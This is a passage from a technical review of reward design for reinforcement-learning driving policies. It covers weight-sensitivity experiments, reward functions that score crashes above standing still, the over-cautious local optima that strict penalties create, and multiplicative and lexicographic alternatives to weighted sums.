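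### One policy, six changes

In their May 2026 benchmark, Distelzweig and colleagues found much smaller and tidier effects. They trained a single policy by self-play under many randomly drawn weights and gave it the weights as an input, so they could change them later without retraining. They started from a "normal" setting of six numbers, two of which are thresholds rather than weights, and changed one number at a time. They tested the policy in 1,000 busy traffic scenes, where the other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model.

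| Change | At-fault collisions (%) | Left the road (%) | Comfort violations per drive | Mean speed (m/s) | Distance from lane centre (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 1.3 | 0.62 | 8.95 | 0.421 |
| Speed limit from 20 to 10 m/s | 3.6 | 0.7 | 4.83 | 6.72 | 0.391 |
| Collision weight from 3 to 0.3 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 0.47 | 9.16 | 0.434 |
| Comfort weight from 0.015 to 0 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 5.12 | 9.79 | 0.437 |
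| Lane-direction weight from 0.013 to 0.00025 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 8.93 | 0.417 |
| Lane-centre weight from 0.02 to 0 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 0.59 | 8.96 | 0.468 |
| Time-to-collision threshold from 3 to 0 s | 4.8 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 9.69 | 0.421 |

Most changes mainly affected the behaviour they were meant to control. Distelzweig and colleagues name two exceptions. Removing the comfort penalty also made the car 0.84 m/s faster, and halving the speed limit made comfort violations nearly eight times as frequent. The researchers presume the car has to slow down more often to stay within the lower limit. Cutting the lane-direction weight to about a fiftieth had no clear effect even on its own target, the share of time the car spent out of line with its lane, which went from 0.100 to 0.099.

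Cutting the collision weight tenfold, from 3 points to 0.3, added only 12 crashes per 1,000 drives. The full penalty shrank less than the weight did, because it also includes 0.1 points for every m/s of speed. At 10 m/s, it fell from 4 points to 1.3, about a third of its original size. A crash also still ends the drive, so the car forfeits the reward for arriving.

The comfort row is the most relevant to the conflict between comfort and safety. Without the comfort penalty, the car broke the comfort limits about eight times as often. It also had two more collisions per 1,000 drives, but that difference is well within chance. This test therefore provides no evidence that a modest comfort penalty makes crashes more likely. The table does not list the share of drives completed, so we can't tell whether the faster car also reached its goal more often.

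Changing several parameters together can reverse the effect of one of them. In a separate test, Distelzweig and colleagues ran a "cautious" setting with more than twice the normal comfort weight, yet the car broke the comfort limits markedly more often than in the normal setting. The cautious setting also had a low speed limit and a long time-to-collision threshold, which, according to the researchers, kept the car slowing down and adjusting its speed to preserve a wide gap.

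### Turning the comfort weight up in steps

Removing a penalty tests only the two ends of its weight's range. Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, tried six levels of a comfort weight between 0 and 1, with 20 episodes at each. The comfort term penalises jerk and abrupt changes in steering, throttle, speed and acceleration. Their policy drives in the CARLA simulator from camera images labelled by type of object and, like the policy in the previous test, receives the reward weights as an input. They trained it with a version of TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous controls.

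Average jerk and average speed both fell as the comfort weight rose from 0 to 1, and both differed significantly between the two extremes (p < 0.001). The averages appear only in charts. In one right turn at a junction, a car with all the adjustable weight on comfort averaged around 2 m/s, while one with all of it on speed reached about 4.1 m/s. Surmann and colleagues do not break down collisions or completed routes by comfort weight, so it is unclear from the sweep whether the smoother car was also safer.

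It also does not isolate the comfort weight. The policy has four weights, for comfort, speed, aggressiveness and efficiency, which always sum to 1. When the comfort weight is 0, the other three average a third each, and when it is 1, they are all 0. The car may therefore have slowed down partly because the speed reward had disappeared, and jerk may have fallen partly because the aggressiveness term, which rewards strong acceleration, had disappeared too. A cleaner test would raise the comfort weight while keeping the other three fixed, and let the total grow.

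Planners that choose among candidate paths also tend to perform about as well when their weights change. *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes a planner that considers 128 candidate paths, with weights of 0.9 for progress and 0.15 for comfort. On a set of difficult nuPlan scenes, changing the combination of weights affected its performance only slightly. Removing whole terms lowered performance noticeably, and the progress term mattered most.

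Both results can be true. Suppose, for example, that one path scores 0.80 for progress and 1 for comfort, and another scores 0.85 for progress and 0 for comfort.

| Comfort weight | Smooth path | Faster path | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.765 | Smooth |
| 0.075 | 0.795 | 0.765 | Smooth |
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.765 | Faster |

Halving the weight changes the scores but not which path the car chooses, so it drives exactly as before. The car switches to the faster path only when the weight is below 0.045.

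*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) reports a similar result for another planner. None of that planner's weights had to stay within a narrow range, although the researchers chose them by rule of thumb and left systematic tuning for later.

### Why the results differ

Changing the weights did little harm to either planner, but halving one weight cut the skidding car's successful drives by more than half. Retraining probably explains part of the difference.

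A planner can keep the same candidate paths when its weights change, but a new weight can change everything a policy learns if it is retrained from scratch. In QC-SAC, the weight can even change which examples the policy imitates, because the algorithm stores any drive that earns more than the average total reward of the examples already stored.

The task is also hard to learn. SAC, the reinforcement learning algorithm that QC-SAC builds on, succeeded in only 19% of drives without the human examples. The 38% in the worst row could mean that the reward favours bad driving, or that it favours good driving but training failed to find it. If the original policy earns more under the altered reward than the retrained policy does, the training is at fault.

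A policy trained on many weights at once has the opposite weakness. One network has to learn every driving style, and it may respond only weakly to a weight that rarely makes much difference to its return. Distelzweig and colleagues believe the lane-direction weight had no effect because the other reward terms already keep the car aligned with its lane, but the network may instead have become insensitive to that weight during training. Training a few separate policies with fixed weights would distinguish the two explanations.

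The studies also changed the weights by different amounts. Lee and Kong never cut a weight by more than half, whereas Distelzweig and colleagues removed two weights entirely. The size of a cut can mislead, because a tenfold cut in a collision weight is a much smaller change if another part of the penalty stays in place. The effect depends on how much the whole penalty changes relative to the rest of the return.

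The last difference is noise between training runs. Training starts from random network settings and involves random actions, so two runs with identical weights produce different policies. Suppose success rates vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If a researcher trains one policy at each of two weights, and the choice of weight has no effect, the success rates will still differ by 10 points or more about 16% of the time. It would not be surprising to see one such gap by chance in a table with six altered settings.

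The amount of noise varies widely. Rothenhäusler and colleagues trained three policies for each set of limits on acceleration and jerk and tested them on 10,000 scenes. Across the three policies, the share of cars reaching their goals had a standard deviation of at most 0.09 percentage points, so chance differences in training cannot explain the 4-point drop between the aggressive and normal profiles.

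Distelzweig and colleagues also trained three copies of a separate planner with fixed weights. In the busy scenes, its overall score out of 100 had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 3.1 points, depending on the surrounding traffic. Surmann and colleagues trained ten agents, whose driving scores averaged 42% with a standard deviation of 17. Their significance test for the comfort weight compared episodes rather than separately trained agents, so it does not show that another ten agents would all respond the same way.

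### What a sound test needs

A sound test involves training several policies from scratch at each value of the weight and reporting how much they differ. If the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 7 points. With five runs at each value, the standard error of the difference between the averages is about 3 points. The original weights should have as many runs as the alternatives, and no run should be dropped because it turned out badly.

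The values tested for a weight should include zero and extend far enough in both directions to show where driving gets worse. Several intermediate values are needed because driving may stay much the same over a range of weights and then change abruptly. The other weights should stay fixed, which is impossible if all weights must add up to 1. Changing two weights at once, in a few combinations, would reveal interactions like the one in the cautious setting.

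A test of a weight change should report collisions, completed routes, speed, acceleration and jerk separately. Return is a poor measure because changing a weight also changes how the reward function scores the same drive. A stationary car has no jerk, so time spent stopped can make a drive seem smoother. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* avoids this problem by measuring smoothness only while the car moves faster than 0.5 m/s.

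Collisions are rare, so detecting a change in their rate takes many test drives. A researcher would need about 4,500 independent drives for each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the collision rate from 3.7% to 4.9% at the usual 5% significance level. Testing every policy in the same scenes reduces that number, because differences between easy and hard scenes then largely cancel out.

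Published work falls well short of this standard. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, examined about 100 papers that use the CARLA simulator. They criticise experiments for covering only "a small set of handcrafted reward variants", although they cite just one paper for this, and they call for systematic sensitivity studies. More than 70 of the papers have a collision term, but only four penalise jerk and five have a term for braking, so there is little evidence on comfort. The papers also use a total of 95 different evaluation metrics, which makes it hard to combine their results.

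Computing time is sometimes a good reason to skip such tests, depending on how long each policy is trained. Distelzweig and colleagues trained each of their policies for 100 billion steps, which took about 20 hours on eight graphics processors. Five runs at each of seven values of a single weight, 35 runs in total, would take 29 days. Rothenhäusler and colleagues used only 2 billion steps per policy. At the 1.7 million steps per second that Distelzweig and colleagues report, a run of that length would take about 20 minutes, and all 35 would take about half a day.

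## When does a reward favour standing still, and when does it favour crashing?

A reward function favours crashing over standing still if the car collects more points before the impact than the crash takes away. It favours standing still if the best driving the car can manage so far earns less than not moving. The same reward function can do both at different stages of training.

### Three drives

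Knox and colleagues compare three cases. In one the car arrives, in another it drives well until it crashes halfway, and in the third it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would rank arriving first, staying parked second and crashing last, so a reward function should give them returns in that order. Checking whether it does takes some arithmetic but doesn't require training an agent.

They calculated the three undiscounted returns for nine reward functions published from 2017 to 2020. Where a paper did not give the trip length, they estimated it or assumed 1 km.

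| Task | Year | Parked | Crash halfway | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streets crowded with pedestrians | 2019 | −120 | −2,342 | −31 |
| Crossing an intersection | 2018 | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout | 2019 | −50 | 602 | 1,225 |
| Town, original CARLA reward | 2017 | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| Town, CIRL | 2018 | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 |
| Racing game | 2018 | 0 | 532,980 | 1,065,960 |
| Motorway | 2019 | 0 | 674 | 1,358 |
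| Town, with a separate motion planner | 2020 | −3,711 | 175 | 550 |
| Town, from camera images | 2020 | 25 | 599 | 1,200 |

Only the first two functions get the order right. The other seven score the crash above staying parked. (Knox and colleagues print −516 for the crash in the first row, which leaves out the part of the penalty that grows with speed. The value in the table includes it and agrees with the rest of their calculation.)

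Most of the seven reward functions give points for speed or distance at every time step and deduct a modest amount for a crash. CIRL gives 60 points per step at 60 km/h and deducts 100 for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian, so the car makes up for the penalty in 0.2 seconds. In the last row, the car loses 1 point for a crash, as much as it gains in a single step at the right speed.

Under these functions, a car that crashes loses mainly the reward it would have earned on the rest of the trip. With the original CARLA reward, a car that crashes halfway ends up 502 points behind one that arrives, and 500 of those points are for the metres it never drove. A car that crashes 10 metres before its destination loses only about 12 points.

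A crash can score higher than staying parked even with discounting. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the last row, the crash still earns about 100 points and the parked car about 16.

Arriving scores highest in all nine functions, so each favours arriving whenever the car can do so safely. A trained car will therefore not necessarily crash on purpose. Ranking a crash above standing still matters when safe arrival is uncertain, because the reward then favours driving on where a sensible person would stay at home.

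### How much risk a reward accepts

The second test of Knox and colleagues measures that risk. Suppose a share p of trips end in arrival and the rest in a crash halfway. The reward function is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the return of each drive. At that point the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash, plus half of the trip that ends in the crash, so

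kilometres per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

A policy that gets further than this between crashes earns more by driving. One that crashes more often earns more by staying parked.

For the crowded streets, p is 0.9617 and a trip is 40 metres long, which gives about one crash per kilometre. For the intersection, it is one crash every 110 metres. Knox and colleagues compared these figures with police-reported crashes in the United States. As a low bar, they estimated the crash rate of a legally drunk driver aged 16 or 17 by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. None of the nine functions requires driving that safe. Even the strictest allows a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager, which implies that the teenager crashes roughly once every 2,000 km.

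The comparison is rough, because simulators count minor scrapes that police records can miss, and a racing game should not be held to the safety standards of a public road. But the difference is a factor of 2,000, so it would still be large even if the comparison were quite inaccurate.

Newer reward functions can fail the tests too. *CaRL* proposes a reward of 100 points for a whole route, minus 1 for a collision, so a crash halfway earns 49 points and a parked car none. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained cars on a map of Tartu in Estonia with a reward of 0.25 points per waypoint. At the strictest setting, a collision costs 1 point plus 0.1 for every m/s of speed. If we ignore the much smaller rewards for lane position and movement, a 400-metre drive at 10 m/s past eight waypoints earns 2 points on arrival and −1 after a crash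 halfway, while staying parked earns 0. That order is right, but p is only one third, so driving scores as well as parking on average even with a crash every 400 metres.

The Tartu cars drove far better than that. Across three CARLA benchmarks, the better of the two policies had 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian. A lenient reward can produce a fairly careful driver because every crash lowers the return, however little. But this incentive weakens as crashes become rare. On those 400-metre drives, a car that crashed once every 100 km would lose only about 0.6% of its return to crashes, so the reward would provide little incentive to drive more safely.

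In the same study, each car in training had its own weight on the crash penalty, drawn at random between 0 and 1. Cars with a weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of random pairs would include such a car. Those pairs therefore collided around four times as often as the others. A low weight on the penalty for leaving the road had a similar effect, but raising that weight above 0.25 made no further difference.

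### Why a strict penalty can stop a car from learning

The obvious remedy is a larger crash penalty. Suppose every trip is 10 km long, arriving earns 1 point, staying parked earns 0 and a crash costs c. The indifference equation becomes

0 = p − (1 − p) × c, so p/(1 − p) = c

and the reward accepts one crash every 10 × (c + 0.5) kilometres. The last three columns of the table show the average return per trip for policies of different skill.

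| Crash penalty c | Accepts a crash every | Crashes in 1 of 100 trips | 1 of 10,000 | 1 of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 105 km | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 10,005 km | −9.01 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 1,000,005 km | −999.01 | −9.00 | 0.90 |

Requiring a million kilometres per crash means setting the crash penalty at about 100,000 points. A learner that crashes once in 100 trips then averages −999 points per trip, and it can raise that to 0 by not moving. Even a policy that crashes once in 10,000 trips, or about every 100,000 km, would score higher by staying parked.

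A reward should favour parking over crashing every hundredth trip, but a parked car gets no practice. A beginner that drives a little more also crashes a little more, so each update makes driving less likely. Eventually the car hardly moves, and it never learns that careful driving would earn a point per trip. Training can therefore produce an over-cautious car even when the best possible policy under the reward is an excellent driver.

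Deducting points for standing still discourages it but also makes crashes more acceptable. With c at 10, a penalty of 1 point for staying parked lowers the indifference point from 105 km per crash to 50 km. The function for crowded streets deducts 1 point per second, so without a time limit, a car that stood still for 39 minutes would lose as many points as one that crashed.

### Getting out of the trap

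Knox and colleagues suggest two ways out, neither of which they tested. The first is to begin with a policy that already drives well.

With a penalty of 100,000, driving scores higher than parking only if the car crashes less than once in about 100,000 trips, so the starting policy would already have to meet the standard that training is supposed to reach. Simulated drivers can crash far more often than that. The unrestricted policies of Rothenhäusler and colleagues reached their goals about 206 times as often as they collided. If a goal were worth 1 point, parking would score higher than driving with those policies under any crash penalty above about 206.

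A good initial policy could still help, since training changes it gradually and it might learn to drive more safely before it learns to stand still. But the return gives no reason to expect that order, and stopping is much easier to learn than safer driving.

Imitating human drivers throughout training may work better. The appendix to *CaRL* discusses a method by Lu and colleagues whose reward only penalised collisions and leaving the road. In traffic that reacts to the car, the best policy under that reward is never to move. Their car still learned to drive, partly because it was also imitating people and partly because the simulated traffic replayed recordings, so it would run into a stationary car.

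The starting situation can also affect whether a reward favours standing still. *CaRL* also trained a policy on a weighted sum that used the weights of the nuPlan score. Under this reward, a stationary car can earn 11 of the 16 points, losing only those for progress. This did little harm in nuPlan, where each drive begins at the speed of the recorded human driver and replayed traffic can hit a car that stops. In preliminary experiments in CARLA, the same kind of reward made driving worse, which *CaRL* attributes to the incentive not to drive.

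The second suggestion of Knox and colleagues is to start with a small crash penalty and raise it during training until it reaches its proper value. If a share q of trips end in a crash, driving beats parking as long as

c < (1 − q)/q

A car that crashes once in 100 trips will keep driving as long as the crash penalty is below 99. For a car that crashes once in 10,000 trips, the limit is 9,999. Raising the penalty during training should therefore work in theory, provided that the increases follow the car's measured crash rate and not a fixed timetable. If the penalty reaches 1,000 while the car still crashes once in 100 trips, the average return from driving is −9, and standing still is again the better option.

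Measuring the crash rate takes more trips as crashes become rarer. To be 95% confident that a car crashes less than once in 100,000 trips, a researcher needs about 300,000 trips without a crash, or 3 million km. Fast simulators make that distance conceivable. According to Sisask and colleagues, GIGAFLOW's cars covered more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which they hit something or left the road. A car that never meets the standard will end up parked once the penalty is at full strength, which is the right outcome.

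### Waiting at a green light

Other terms can reward standing still directly. Roach, a planner from 2021 that became popular among researchers using CARLA, has a reward similar to the one in the last row of the first table. That function gives, at each time step,

r = r_speed + 0.5 × r_position + 0.5 × r_heading

The speed term is 1 − |desired speed − actual speed|/40, with speeds in km/h. Handwritten rules set the desired speed, which is zero at a red light. The position and heading terms are zero when the car is on its planned path and pointing along it, and negative otherwise. A car standing at a red light therefore gets the full point at every step.

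Suppose a light is red for 20 seconds and green for 5, and the desired speed on green is 40 km/h. A car that stays still on green earns nothing for 50 steps and then 1 point per step for the next 200, so it gets 200 of a possible 250 points, or 80%, without steering or risking a collision while driving. A skilled driver can earn more than that by setting off. A beginner that keeps getting the speed wrong, drifts off its path and crashes probably can't, so it earns more by waiting for the next red.

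*CaRL* reports this behaviour in cars trained on the Roach reward. After about 2 million training steps, one car stood still at a green light. CARLA's lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly, so waiting earns more reward.

Many training runs eventually stopped showing this behaviour, but traces of it seemed to remain. One fully trained car slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached a green light and sped up to 5 m/s after passing it. The researchers presume that slowing down made the car more likely to catch the next red. It may instead have slowed so that it could stop if the light changed, and one approach is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

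The Roach setup can also make a car stop in the middle of a fast road. A route-planning algorithm chooses the lane in advance, and the episode ends if the car strays more than 3.5 metres from it. When the route changes lanes at a fixed point and another vehicle is in the way, the car has to stop and wait for a gap. The car often did not stop, and the two vehicles collided.

### Why larger mini-batches stopped the car

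The Roach reward caused a more serious failure when *CaRL* increased the mini-batch size, a training setting unrelated to driving. *CaRL* used PPO, a standard learning algorithm that alternates between collecting experience and updating the policy. Each update averages over a mini-batch, a set number of time steps drawn from that experience. The average driving score fell from 34 with mini-batches of 256 steps to 2 with 1,024, and on many routes the car got stuck not driving. By the end of training with the larger mini-batches, it had begun to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer.

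The formula above shows why a car might get stuck there. If the desired speed is 30 km/h, a stationary car on its path earns 0.25 points per step, or 25 points in ten seconds. A car that accelerates without steering earns at most 1 point per step until it leaves its path, when it loses a point and the episode ends. Even if it reached the desired speed instantly, it would have to stay on the path for 2.7 seconds to earn more than the stationary car earns in ten.

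To do better than standing still, the car has to learn to accelerate and steer together. Accelerating alone lowers its return, and turning the wheel while stationary gains nothing. Researchers call this a local optimum, where no small change raises the return but a larger one would.

Averages over mini-batches of 1,024 steps vary less than averages over 256, which makes updates smoother. *CaRL* hypothesises that chance is then less likely to push a policy out of a local optimum. A simpler explanation, that the policy received fewer updates, may also have contributed. The larger mini-batches came from collecting four times as much experience before each round of updates. If the total amount of experience stayed the same, the policy received only a quarter as many updates and may have needed more time.

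Fewer updates cannot fully explain the low score, however. The driving score rose when the researchers made the same change with their own, simpler reward, so the reward clearly mattered. The low score alone would not have shown this, because Roach's score also fell to 2 when they raised its learning rate 25-fold and changed nothing else.

The function in the last row of the first table gives 599 points for crashing halfway and 25 for staying parked, yet cars trained with a close variant of it learned to stay parked. To get halfway, a car must drive well for 500 metres, which a beginner cannot do. A beginner that crashes after one second earns at most 9 points, and after two seconds at most 19, so it does better parked. Knox and colleagues' tests show how much risk the reward makes worthwhile for a car that can already drive. To find out whether a car will start driving at all, a designer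 should also compare standing still with a beginner's short, clumsy drives.

### Stuck behind a slow lorry

A car can also learn to follow slow traffic indefinitely. In the camera-based function, the handwritten rules lower the desired speed for an obstacle ahead. If they treat a slow lorry as an obstacle, a car that matches the lorry's speed gets the full speed reward, and there is no separate reward for distance. Overtaking would take the car more than 2 metres from its planned path, which ends the episode with a one-point penalty. Following the lorry indefinitely then earns the most reward, so more training would not teach the car to overtake.

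Rewarding distance helps, but overtaking can still lower the reward at first. *CaRL* rebuilds the reward of Think2Drive, another CARLA planner. This reward gives up to 1 point per step for the right speed and 1 point per metre travelled, and deducts 0.25 points per step for every metre between the car and its route. Behind a lorry doing 3 m/s, with steps of 0.1 seconds, the car earns 1.3 points per step. If it pulls out by 3.5 metres and passes at 11 m/s, it earns at most about 1.2. It can earn about 2.1 once it returns to its lane, so a policy has to complete the whole manoeuvre before it can learn that overtaking increases the reward.

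Some designers reward overtaking itself. The motorway function in the first table gives 0.5 points for each vehicle passed and deducts 0.25 for each lane change, so these two terms add up to zero when the car pulls out, passes one vehicle and pulls back in. Li and colleagues describe other functions with separate rewards for leaving the lane, passing and returning. These teach the car how to overtake, but the designer still has to decide how to weigh an overtake against the risk.

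### Penalties for stopping too early

Instead of removing the cause, a designer can penalise the stop. Dubey, Agrawal and Kasad (2020), in *Autonomous Braking and Throttle System*, did this with a reward adapted from the braking agent of Chae and colleagues. Their simulated car approaches a stationary obstacle from 60 metres away at between 30 and 100 km/h. It gets 0.5 points for every safe step of 0.1 seconds. If it stops too early, the episode ends and it loses

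0.01 × d² + 15

points, where d is the distance to the obstacle in metres. Coming within 5 metres of the obstacle counts as a collision and costs 50 points, plus a few more that depend mainly on speed.

| Event | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Early stop, 20 m away | 19 |
| Early stop, 40 m away | 31 |
| Early stop, 55 m away | 45 |
| Collision at 15 m/s | about 52 |
| Early stop, 100 m away | 115 |

The order of the penalties is sensible as long as the obstacle is within about 60 metres, as it was in this experiment. If the formula were reused for a car that detects obstacles at 100 metres, it would penalise a very early stop more than twice as heavily as a crash.

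The penalty also applies only to stopping. A car that creeps towards the obstacle keeps collecting 5 points per second for safe steps, which encourages it to creep. The paper does not define how far from the obstacle a stop must be to count as early, so it is hard to say how much reward the car would gain by creeping.

The results are too limited to show whether the penalty works. In the task with the stationary obstacle, the return rose until about episode 750 of 2,000 and then levelled off. The only test drive shown in detail comes from a second task with a similar reward. In that drive, the car stopped for a vehicle crossing an intersection and then drove on. Dubey and colleagues do not report how often their cars crashed or stopped early, and they did not train a car without the penalty for comparison.

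### Blocked cars in the Tartu study

A car may also stand still for reasons that have little to do with the reward. When Sisask and colleagues tested their Tartu policies on CARLA routes, the car became blocked in 17% of scenarios.

In one case, the car pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming towards it. Both braked in time, and then neither gave way. In self-play, the oncoming car can learn to help resolve a standoff, but CARLA's cars never learned to. The researchers conclude that their own policies rely too heavily on the cooperation of others.

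In the other situation, the car stopped in the middle of a tight turn even when it had room to finish. The researchers suspect that the training map had no similar turns.

Comparisons between policies also suggest that the reward is not the main cause of blocking. Sisask and colleagues trained two kinds of neural network on the same reward, and one became blocked 2.4 to 4.3 times as often as the other, depending on the benchmark. GIGAFLOW, whose reward they largely followed, had no blocked cars in the same benchmarks.

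The reward may still have contributed to the standoffs. The tests used the highest crash weight from training, so a collision subtracted at least 1 point, while reaching the next waypoint added 0.25. Counting only that waypoint, moving increases the expected reward only if the chance of a collision is below 20%. Repeating the tests with a lower crash weight would show whether the penalty kept the cars from moving.

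The reward was more clearly at fault in some of the failures at traffic lights. It deducted points for crossing the stop line on red, but the line covered only the lane entering the intersection. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected, the car drove around the line through the oncoming lane. They propose adding a penalty for driving through an intersection on red.

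The other 84% or so arose because the training reward used a slightly different rule from CARLA's test. The reward penalised a car for touching the line while the light was red, whereas CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but is not yet fully inside the intersection when the light turns red.

The reward had no term for stop signs. The Tartu map does not distinguish them from yield signs, which are much more common there, and the researchers did not want the car to stop without a reason. Of 117 violations in CARLA, 62% happened when the car had nobody to yield to. In another 24%, the car yielded but stopped before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

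The reward also gave the cars no points for letting pedestrians cross. In 64 test scenes with someone waiting at a crosswalk, the car stopped in 39%. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14% of scenes, passed behind them in 71%, and drove across in front of them in 15%.

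## Can the weighted sum be replaced?

The main alternatives to a weighted sum are to multiply the terms, rank them, or set limits on some and maximise the rest. Each removes a choice that is hard to defend but introduces others, so the designer still has to choose numbers by hand. Some of these numbers are easier to check against real passengers than weights are.

### Multiplying instead of adding

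In *CaRL*, the reward for one time step is

r = R × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

where R is the percentage of the route that the car completes in that step. Each p is a penalty factor between 0 and 1. It is 1 while the car obeys a rule and drops when the car breaks it, for example by speeding. Serious faults, such as hitting something or leaving the road, end the episode, so the car forfeits the rest of its route. T is 1 point for a collision or for running a red light, and zero for other faults.

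On a 1 km route, a car travelling at 10 m/s covers 1 metre, or 0.1% of the route, in a 0.1-second step, so it earns 0.1 points. A comfort factor of 0.5 reduces this to 0.05. If the car is also on course to hit something within a second, another factor of 0.5 reduces it to 0.025.

A comfort factor of 0.5 is the lowest possible. There are six comfort limits, on acceleration, jerk and turning, and the factor is

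1 − 0.5 × (number of broken limits) / 6

so a car that breaks one limit still keeps 92% of its reward.

Applying the comfort factor only in the step with the jolt would hardly discourage harsh stops, because a stationary car earns no reward for the factor to reduce. A car that stops from 10 m/s at 9 m/s² covers 5.6 metres while braking, worth 0.56 points, and the final jolt comes when it is no longer moving. The researchers therefore keep the comfort factor in force for 500 steps after a violation, which is 50 seconds in CARLA.

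Suppose the car goes from no braking to 9 m/s² in one step. The jerk of 90 m/s³ exceeds two of the six limits, so the factor stays at 0.83 for the next 50 seconds. At 10 m/s, the car covers half of its 1 km route in that time and loses 8.3 points. If it spends 30 of the 50 seconds at a red light, it loses only 3.3. The smaller penalty for braking before a long wait is probably an unintended effect of the formula.

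The comfort factor has to stay above zero because an untrained agent can't avoid breaking the limits. If one jolt reduced the factor to zero, driving for the next 50 seconds would earn no more than standing still, and the agent would have nothing to learn from.

This design handles emergency braking better than many weighted sums do. The comfort factor can remove at most half of the reward still to come, while a crash removes all of it and subtracts 1 more point, so stopping scores higher than crashing however harshly the car brakes. The total reward is also limited to 100 points per route, so a car can't collect points by waiting at green lights, as it could with the Roach reward.

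The reward must still discourage delay, and it does so through the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a delay of 0.9 seconds lowers the value of a long remaining route by about 8%. Breaking one comfort limit lowers it by about the same amount. A car trained on this reward should therefore break a comfort limit if that saves a second. The researchers give no reason to think that a passenger would make the same choice, and a different discount factor would change how much time the car must save to justify breaking a limit.

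### What the multiplied reward achieved

The cleanest comparison in *CaRL* changes only the reward and the mini-batch size. With mini-batches of 256 steps, the multiplied reward gave an average driving score of 21, compared with 34 for the Roach reward. With mini-batches of 1,024, its score rose to 38, while the Roach reward's score collapsed. With each reward at its better setting, the multiplied one scored 4 points higher, a modest difference given that five training runs vary by 3 to 7 points.

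Its main advantage is that it works with large mini-batches, which make it practical to train on far more data. After 300 million steps, the driving score reached 64. PDM-Lite, a planner built from handwritten rules, scored 73, but it is given the type of each upcoming hazard in advance. The trained car was 31% faster on average than PDM-Lite but hit other vehicles twice as often. The simulator gave both the exact positions of everything around them, so neither had to interpret camera images.

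None of this is strong evidence about comfort, because CARLA's driving score doesn't measure it. The researchers set loose comfort limits in CARLA, where no human reference values exist, and warn that the result might not be comfortable in a real car. The braking limit is 20 m/s², more than twice what a dry road allows. The jerk limit of 30 m/s³ lets a car reach full braking in a third of a second without penalty.

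The nuPlan simulator does measure comfort, and there the multiplied reward did worse than a weighted sum. The table compares the policy trained on the multiplied reward with the earlier one, which the researchers trained on a sum with nuPlan's own weights. They tested both in replayed traffic and in traffic that reacts to the car.

| Planner | Score, replayed | Score, reactive | Comfort, replayed | Comfort, reactive |
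|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied reward | 91.3 | 90.6 | 89.1 | 88.6 |
| Weighted sum | 93.9 | 93.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 |
| PDM-Closed (handwritten rules) | 92.8 | 92.1 | 95.1 | 94.7 |

The weighted sum had twice as much training, so the comparison is not quite fair. It also used the same weights as the test, and the researchers don't recommend it outside nuPlan. Still, the 8-point gap in comfort matters to anyone who wants a smooth ride.

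The size of the penalty may explain part of it. A nuPlan drive lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner, so the researchers added a bonus for every step without a serious fault. The bonus makes up 60 of the 100 points and progress the other 40. If the car breaks one comfort limit at the start, it loses at most a twelfth of those 40 points, or 3.3 points. The comfort penalty lasts until the end of the drive, so the car loses no more points for breaking the same limit again.

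The bonus is itself a term in a weighted sum, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The researchers chose other numbers by hand too:

| Part of the reward | Hand-set numbers |
|---|---|
| Comfort | Six limits, a lowest factor of 0.5, 500 steps |
| Time to collision | Looks 1 second ahead, factor 0.5, 500 steps |
| Speeding | Factor falls to zero at 8 km/h over the limit |
| Lane position | Factor falls to zero at the lane marking |
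| Pavement or oncoming lane | Factor zero |
| Ending an episode | 30 metres off the route, or 90 seconds without moving |
| Final deduction | 1 point for a collision or red light |

With multiplication, the designer no longer has to decide how many points a metre is worth compared with a jolt. Instead, the designer decides what share of its progress a car should lose for a jolt, and for how long. "Lose a twelfth for 50 seconds" is easier to picture than a weight of 0.004, but it is no better justified.

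### Ranking the objectives

If the objectives are ranked, the designer doesn't have to decide how many jolts equal a crash. The car compares its options on the most important objective first and uses the next one only to break a tie. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order, because dictionaries sort words the same way, letter by letter. If safety comes first and comfort last, comfort counts only among options that are equally safe.

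Suppose a car doing 15 m/s can brake at three different rates. The table gives the speed at which it would hit an obstacle.

| Braking (m/s²) | Obstacle 12.5 m away | Obstacle 60 m away |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.2 m/s | No impact |
| 5 | 10 m/s | No impact |
| 9 | No impact | No impact |

At 12.5 metres, only full braking avoids the crash, so the car brakes fully regardless of comfort. At 60 metres, all three options are equally safe, so the car chooses the gentlest for comfort. A weighted sum can also produce both choices, but only if its weights suit both situations.

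The best-known version for driving is the rulebook, from *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* by Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule is a formula that measures how badly an outcome violates it, such as the number of seconds spent above the speed limit. Outcome A is at least as good as outcome B if, for every rule on which A does worse, some higher-ranked rule favours A. The designer may leave two rules unranked against each other, and the car's planner is then free to choose.

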